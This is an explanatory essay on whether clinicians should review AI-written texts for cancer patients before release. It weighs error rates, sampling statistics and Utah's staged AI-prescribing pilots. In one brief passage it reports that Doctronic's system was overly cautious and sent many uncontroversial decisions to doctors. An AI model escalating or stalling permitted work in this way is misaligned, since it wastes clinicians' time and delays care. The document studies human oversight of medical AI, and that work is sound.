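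Both products have access to the patient's record, which gives them an advantage over a patient working alone. A patient who copies one paragraph into a general chatbot may leave out the operation two years ago that explains a strange shadow on the scan. But the products' answers can only be as complete as the record, and they will repeat its errors.

### General chatbots and homemade tools

If a hospital switched off its portal assistant, many patients would use another chatbot. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week (Flinn, 2026, *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*). That month it began rolling out a health section that lets US adults connect their medical records and lab results. In a March poll by KFF, a health policy organization, about one in three US adults said they had used AI for health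 information in the past year. One in five of those users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, so for some people the alternative to a chatbot is no professional advice.

Use among cancer patients may be lower. Only 18.2% of respondents in the Munich survey had ever used an AI system such as ChatGPT for any purpose. However, the respondents' median age was 64, and the survey ended more than a year before the KFF poll.

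Some patients and relatives build their own tools. Peter Yang, a former technology product manager, made one after radiologists found a new mass in the chest of his mother, who had already had breast cancer three times. It turns scattered medical documents into a guide that summarizes what is known, explains terms and lists next steps. Yang expected AI to be most useful for researching the disease but found it helped most with bureaucracy, such as working out which referrals a biopsy required and whom to call. A mistake in these administrative tasks might lead to an extra phone call or a few days' delay, and the person who answers the call will often correct it.

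Other free tools take on riskier work. OncoTeam explains lab results and tracks blood counts and tumor markers. OpenOncology ranks possible drugs using a patient's genetic findings and lays out the evidence for an oncologist to review. None of the tools Flinn describes has FDA clearance, and their developers generally present them as a way to prepare for talking with the care team. The tools also raise questions about who can see the medical data patients enter.

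A chatbot can catch something that a patient's doctors have missed. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas, had a suspicious spot on a prostate MRI, but a biopsy did not confirm cancer and the doctor suggested waiting. Granoff gave ChatGPT the imaging reports and a chart of where the samples had come from. It replied that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area. Granoff has since been diagnosed with prostate cancer. Journalists are more likely to hear stories like this than stories of patients who had a needless second biopsy on a chatbot's advice, so these stories can't show how often the advice is good.

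Some patients also get their first kind words from a chatbot. In *No Patient Should Learn of Stage IV Cancer From a Portal Notification*, patient advocate Grace Cordovano describes a patient who found ChatGPT sympathetic after getting such news. Cordovano is glad that patients have language models when no doctor or nurse is available, but calls it inexcusable to fail to notify a patient of a cancer diagnosis.

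### What is known about harm

There is no good estimate of how often unreviewed AI explanations harm cancer patients. The national survey and the Dallas survey covered results, not AI explanations of them. The studies of errors in drafts show what could go wrong, but they did not track whether patients believed wrong statements or acted on them. The OncoEducate and AMIE studies don't provide an estimate either, because clinicians approved the handouts and supervised the chats.

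The harm from leaving patients without an explanation is also uncertain, though there is some evidence of distress. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of people with lung nodules, most of which turn out to be harmless. Six to eight weeks after the finding, 9.4% reported moderate distress about the nodule and 7.2% severe distress. People were more distressed if a clinician had not promptly told them about the nodule. But only about 6% of the people in the accompanying trial responded, and other differences between the groups could explain the association.

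Even a simple explanation may help. The same review describes a project that gave a fact sheet to 101 patients with small nodules. Afterwards, 84 said they were less anxious, and their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.2 to 8.1 out of 10. The project had no comparison group and did not test what patients had learned. A fluent but wrong explanation might have improved both results just as much, which is a serious problem for judging AI explanations by patient satisfaction.

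Whether unreviewed explanations do more good than harm could depend heavily on the type of text, as a rough calculation shows. Of 1,000 people who see a test result first, about 66 would say they understood it poorly, according to the national survey. If all 1,000 got an unreviewed AI explanation, and clinically significant errors were as common as the 0.9% found for simplified radiology reports, about nine would receive such an error. The explanations might well do more good than harm. At the 20% rate of serious errors from the better prompt in the Essen tumor board study, 200 would receive one, and the explanations would be hard to justify. The comparison is crude because a confusing report and a false explanation do different kinds of damage, and because cancer patients may find their reports harder to understand than the average person in the survey did.

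Hospitals may also notice more easily when a text frightens patients than when it wrongly reassures them. A patient frightened by an unexplained phrase such as "cannot exclude metastasis" is likely to call the clinic, but one wrongly reassured by an AI explanation has no reason to. A hospital that counted only complaints and anxious messages could therefore judge an AI assistant successful even if it gave patients false comfort.

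A trial could measure this directly by randomly assigning patients with a new scan report to receive the report alone, with an immediate AI explanation, or with an explanation that a clinician approves within a day. A few days later, researchers would ask each patient factual questions about their own scan, measure distress with a validated questionnaire, and check whether the patient had booked the recommended follow-up. Serious harm would probably be rare, so the trial would need thousands of patients to measure it well, but a few hundred might be enough to detect a large difference in understanding.

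## Whether every text should be reviewed

Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals have to use arguments and indirect evidence to decide whether a clinician should approve every AI-written text, some of them or none. The main arguments on both sides rely on assumptions that are true of only some texts.

### Arguments for reviewing every text

A model can use only the information it receives, and clinicians often know things about a patient that nobody has entered in the record. If a text has to fit the patient, a clinician has to check it. Timothy Burdick, one of the Dartmouth researchers who studied portal replies, told Today's Hospitalist that he doesn't foresee a time when a portal can answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first. Physicians have made a similar argument in Utah, where the state lets an AI system from Doctronic renew some prescriptions. One physician told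 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when they come back after six months.

The first premise is sound, but the conclusion follows only if the reviewer has the missing knowledge. An oncologist who saw the patient last week probably does, but a nurse covering a shared inbox may have only the chart, which the model could also read. Patients know many of the missing facts, and software can ask for them. Doctronic's system must screen for new side effects and confirm allergies before it renews a prescription, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This works for questions the designers thought of in advance. It would have helped the woman with nausea, whose physician thought to ask whether she was pregnant, only if that question was on the list.

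A clinician should control when patients receive a text that contains bad news, such as a new diagnosis or a poor prognosis. Such news can do more harm if the patient is alone when it arrives, and choosing the moment takes some knowledge of the person. AMGA, the association of medical groups, takes the same position on the release of test results.

This argument is weak for an explanation of a scan, because the patient can often read the report already, but much stronger when the AI-written text contains news that the record does not. A scan report may describe new tumors in the liver without mentioning survival, but a chat assistant asked "What does this mean for me?" could answer with an estimate in months. Some patients want that estimate, and others have told their oncologist that they don't. A review rule also has to let the clinician hold back a correct text and phone the patient instead,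 because just clicking "approve" on a Friday evening involves no judgment about when the patient should get the news.

Many people also feel that someone must be responsible for what a patient reads. They argue that a harmed patient needs someone to hold responsible, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a text they have never read, so a clinician must read every text. Several participants in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, a workshop study, said that human oversight added accountability and made them trust AI more.

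The second premise is the weak one because it does not hold for organizations. Utah also allows the company Nolla Health to let its AI prescribe acne treatments. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, including prescriptions that no physician saw beforehand. A hospital could accept the same responsibility for unreviewed texts. A clinician's name on a text, however, guarantees little by itself. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight.

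The most persuasive argument for reviewing every text is that an error can lead to a patient's death or a missed chance of cure. Review prevents some of these errors, and the few minutes it takes a nurse are minor by comparison. Researchers who have examined drafts closely tend to accept this argument. Cao and colleagues conclude that human review remains necessary before radiation oncology replies go to patients, and Pakull calls clinician oversight in oncology "structurally required."

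This argument is convincing for advice about a fever but much less so for directions to the parking garage. Waiting for review can also do harm. If a woman on chemotherapy writes at night that she has a fever, a reply held until morning for approval could hurt her as badly as a wrong one. She would be better off if the portal immediately told her to call a particular number right away, using a message that a clinician had approved months earlier for anyone on chemotherapy who mentions a fever.

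### Arguments against

Reviewers miss errors. One argument against relying on review is that it also gives false reassurance, because people relax once they believe someone has checked a text, so patients could end up no safer. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* describes clinician oversight as a fragile safeguard, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynecologic cancer, calls for oversight that is active rather than symbolic. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* cites experimental evidence that human oversight makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations without necessarily making decisions more accurate, but also evidence that combining people and AI can reduce medical errors.

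A weak check is better than none if nothing else changes. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch half of them, so 1% of patients receive one. If the hospital would have tested its prompt properly without reviewers to rely on, and reduced the error rate to 0.8%, then review has left patients slightly less safe. None of the studies discussed here measured how often hospitals skip testing because a nurse will read the drafts. This risk is a better reason to both test and review than to stop reviewing. Danielle Bitterman, the Boston oncologist, also wants both, according to Mass General Brigham. She calls for training for the clinicians who supervise the models and for systems that monitor the models' quality.

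Another objection to reviewing every text is that review takes time. Patients look for answers while they wait, and if what they find is worse than the hospital's unreviewed text, the hospital should release the text immediately. Nolla makes a related argument for its acne service, which it says will close "the access gap" caused by the wait for a dermatologist and the cost of a visit, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

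The objection about delay applies to test results that patients can already read. It does not apply to a handout given during a visit, because nobody is waiting for it. It is also no longer obvious that a patient's own chatbot is worse than the hospital's tool, since the chatbot may run on a newer model and some patients can now connect it to their medical records. A long wait might also be a reason to hire another reviewer rather than to stop reviewing.

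Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argues that AI should do routine work alone because that work takes up much of clinicians' limited time, which sicker patients need more. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, he asks whether someone with melanoma would want dermatologists to be busy with basic acne cases.

This assumes that the hours saved go to sicker patients. The clinic in the earlier cost example, which spent 10 hours a week on review, could use that time for 20 half-hour appointments, but it could also cut staff. There is no answer yet from Doctronic's pilot in Utah. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were planned for later phases. Where drafts still need a lot of editing, dropping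 review saves time only by passing their faults on to the patient, which Seegmiller and colleagues call "irresponsibility."

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

The last argument against review is that models may be more accurate than many of the clinicians who check their texts. If they are, and if less accurate reviewers tend to spoil more accurate work, then review makes the texts worse.

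Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports evidence for the first premise. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge each other's conclusions. In simulated versions of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians. Microsoft presents the system as an aid to clinicians, so the case against review is an inference from these figures.

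The comparison has limits even for diagnosis. TechCrunch objected that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams (reported in 박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). The study was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

More importantly, a hospital needs different numbers to decide whether review helps. Suppose a share e of drafts contain a serious error, reviewers correct a share c of those drafts, and they introduce a serious error into a share d of the good ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

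e × c > (1 − e) × d

If 20% of drafts are wrong and reviewers correct half of them, review reduces the number of wrong drafts as long as reviewers spoil fewer than 12.5% of the good ones. If only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.5%. The case against reviewing every text therefore becomes stronger as models improve. In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits did lower the quality of the diagnoses more often than they raised it.

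Diagnostic accuracy doesn't reveal c or d. A doctor who replaced every diagnosis they disagreed with might lower a system's accuracy from 83% toward 36%. The same doctor could safely correct an infusion date or remove a drug that the patient stopped last month, because that takes only a look at the record or a good memory. When a model writes to someone with cancer, the care team usually knows the diagnosis already, but the text can still omit the night phone number or describe a palliative treatment as if it might cure the disease.

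*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that raters often judged models' replies clearer, more complete and more empathetic than physicians' replies, but the studies it reviewed lacked data on patient safety and health outcomes. These ratings are a fair reason to discourage reviewers from rewriting the style of a good draft, but not a reason for them to stop checking the facts.

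### Approving a handout once

The simplest compromise between reviewing every text and reviewing none is to approve a standard handout and reuse it, as the OncoEducate team did. This works only if the text stays exactly as the clinician approved it, patients on the same treatment need the same information, and medical advice doesn't change. The last condition is the easiest to forget. A handout that was correct in January may be wrong by June because a drug has a new warning, and no one has a reason to reread it. An expiry date and a named owner would help. If staff ask the model for a "slightly simpler" version, the result is a new draft that the old approval doesn't cover.

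Hospitals can extend the rule to texts that are only partly standard. Pakull's team in Essen split the lay tumor board record into fixed and variable parts. Constrained decoding keeps the model's output within a set structure, and a template then adds the fixed wording, so clinicians need to review only the variable parts. In pilot runs, telling the model to fill in a template was not enough, because it changed headings, added sections and left out required fields.

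The method is less helpful where the risk is greatest. The olaparib error, in which a draft recommended a drug from the prompt's example, occurred in a variable section. Essen also uses two structures, one for patients with a treatment recommendation and one for those without. If the software picked the wrong one, the patient would receive approved sentences about a situation that wasn't theirs. But fixed text is especially useful in cancer care because a clinic can write its fever instruction once and have the software insert it into every text about chemotherapy, so the model cannot leave it out.

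### Reviewing by risk

*Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that human oversight of every AI output is not always practical or necessary. It proposes guidelines in which the amount of oversight depends on the harm a patient could suffer. For cancer texts, three tiers might look like this:

| Content | Possible serious error | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment details | The patient misses an infusion | Software compares the date with the schedule, and staff check a sample |
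| Side-effect advice | The patient stays home with an infection | A nurse or pharmacist approves each text, while fixed emergency instructions appear immediately |
| New diagnosis or prognosis | The patient refuses a treatment that could cure, or learns the prognosis alone | The treating oncologist approves the text and chooses when to release it |

Tiered review assumes that someone can sort texts correctly before reading them closely, but a single message often belongs in more than one tier. The woman who wrote about her fever also asked about her pathology report and her next infusion, so her message belongs in all three. A clinic that sorted it by its last question would treat it as a scheduling request. The strictest tier's rule should apply to the whole reply.

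Automatic sorting is not yet reliable. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that even the best set-ups misclassified a substantial fraction of patients' messages and did not reliably identify those that needed urgent review by a clinician. The paper suggests that hospitals could eventually accept some low-risk messages automatically, with audits, when the models all label them as suitable for self-care. A person would still see every message labeled urgent and every message the models label differently. The paper's estimate of how well this might work is an upper bound because it assumes that clinicians correctly classify every case sent to them.

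A clinic may also put a whole type of text in the wrong tier. Doctronic's list of drugs eligible for prescription renewal originally included one for irregular heartbeats. That drug and several others came off the list after safety concerns, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

### Holding back only flagged texts

Under another rule, software reads every draft and sends only suspicious ones to a clinician. *MedVAL* (2025), which uses language models to check medical text, sorts outputs into four risk levels. Level 1 texts are safe to use without further review, and review is optional at level 2. Level 3 texts need a clinician's review and perhaps changes. The hospital should discard or regenerate level 4 texts, or send them to an expert.

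Amoei and colleagues also prefer using triggers to select cases for review, rather than reviewing a fixed share. The triggers include problems in the model's output, such as unsupported citations or different answers to the same input, and facts about the patient, such as a rare or dangerous condition. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it in a working clinic.

The rule assumes that the checking software recognizes errors that the drafting software made. If 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, a clinician who reads them all and catches half of the errors stops 10 bad drafts. If software flags 200 drafts, including 16 of the 20 bad ones, a clinician who reads only those and still catches half stops eight. That looks like a very good tradeoff for a fifth of the reading. The clinician might even catch more than half, because errors are four times as common in the flagged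 drafts as in the full set.

The result is much worse if the errors are omissions. The better of Fox and colleagues' two automated methods detected about 37% of the consultation notes that had something missing. At that rate, the software would flag seven of the 20 bad drafts, and the clinician would stop three or four of those. The 13 unflagged drafts would reach patients without anyone reading them first. A hospital that uses flags should therefore also have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged texts to find out what the software misses.

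Software can also err by referring too many cases. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic's system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Each unnecessary referral uses some of the time that the rule should save.

### How much a clean sample proves

The loosest of these rules is to release texts immediately and check a sample later. It assumes the hospital can tolerate harm to the first patients who receive a bad text, and that a fault will show up in the sample before it affects many more patients. With a small sample, the second assumption often fails. If 1% of texts contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing none.

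When a random sample of n texts contains no serious errors, statisticians put the 95% upper limit on the share of all texts with such errors at about 3/n. If that share is p, the chance that all n texts are free of serious errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column below uses Hartford HealthCare's planned sample of 20 chatbot conversations a day, treating each conversation as one text.

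| Texts checked, all clean | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Days needed at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | 1 |
| 100 | About 3% | 5 |
| 300 | About 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 150 |

If a clinic reviews 300 texts and finds no serious errors, that is good evidence that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below about 0.1% takes 3,000 texts with no serious errors. If one text in the sample has a serious error, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of texts reviewed, so the clinic needs about 470 texts to support the 1% claim. Even 0.1% may be too high for a large organization, since it would mean 1,000 serious errors in a million texts.

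This calculation assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only a share s and find no errors in n texts, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(n × s). At a catch rate of 50%, the limit after 300 texts with no errors found is about 2%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 6,000 such texts. One clinician in the CARE study caught 20% of omissions, and at that rate the limit for 300 texts is 5%.

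The model also has to stay the same. Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after any material version change, which restarts the count. A hospital whose vendor updated the model every 90 days could check 1,800 texts between updates at 20 a day. Its best possible upper limit would be about 0.17%, so it would need a larger sample to show a rate below 0.1%. The hospital also can't pool different kinds of text, because a clean result on 3,000 appointment reminders is not evidence about explanations of a prognosis.

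### Utah's staged approach

Utah combines several of these rules by starting with full review and relaxing it in stages. Nolla's acne pilot began there on October 5, 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Patients scan their faces from five angles and answer health questions, and the AI then decides on a treatment. KSL reports that anything other than a topical drug goes to a clinician.

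Two prescription renewal programs follow the same pattern. Doctronic's covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that the count of reviewed prescriptions restarts for each class of drug. Legion's program must pass a patient to a human clinician at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

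| Stage | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals | Legion, renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each case first | First 100 patients, two physicians each | First 250 renewals in each drug class | First 250 requests |
| Physicians check each case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Second phase | Next 1,000 requests |
| Physicians check a sample | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | About 10% | Monthly random sample |
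| Condition for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events | Consistent safety | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |

Nolla also needs the state's written approval to move to the next stage, ABC News reports, so it cannot loosen its own supervision just because the early results look good. A hospital copying the scheme would need someone to give similar approval, preferably someone outside the department that would save time by reviewing less.

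Even if none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 such patients, the limit would fall to 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, especially since Fadul says the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. The 95% agreement target is harder to interpret. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming an opinion may agree with it too readily, and the target counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. Doctronic handles the second problem better by grading each disagreement by risk. The worst in its first reports were "minor-to-moderate."

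In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They objected that the state had not consulted the board and that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That addresses the concern about missing assessments only in the first phase, but the concern matters most in the later phases. Boyd told KSL that board members had taken part in developing the acne pilot.

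### What would be different in oncology

Nolla chose acne because it is well understood and low risk. Patients can see whether a cream is working or irritating their skin, and they report their progress every week. Mistakes in cancer texts can stay hidden for much longer. If a message wrongly tells someone that a follow-up scan is optional, the harm may not show until the cancer returns a year later. Nolla's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. An oncology clinic could see no adverse events in that time and still be sending out dangerous advice, so it would have to check the texts themselves rather than wait for patients to be harmed.

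A cancer center also writes about many more situations. If it followed Doctronic's example and restarted the count for each type of text, it would need about 300 error-free texts per type to show an error rate below about 1%. For 40 types, that is 12,000 texts, or 600 hours of review at three minutes each. A center might never write 300 texts about a rare cancer, and a new drug or guideline could make earlier results irrelevant. It could reasonably relax review of appointment messages first, because errors in them are easy to check and enough texts would accumulate quickly, while clinicians continue to approve every text about prognosis.

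Agreement with physicians would also be a poor test of readiness. The six clinicians who rated replies to radiation oncology messages often disagreed about whether a reply was correct, so even another oncologist might not meet a 95% target. A clinic could ask a narrower question, such as whether the text contains anything that two oncologists, judging separately, would refuse to send. After one confirmed case, clinicians would go back to reviewing that type of text before release.
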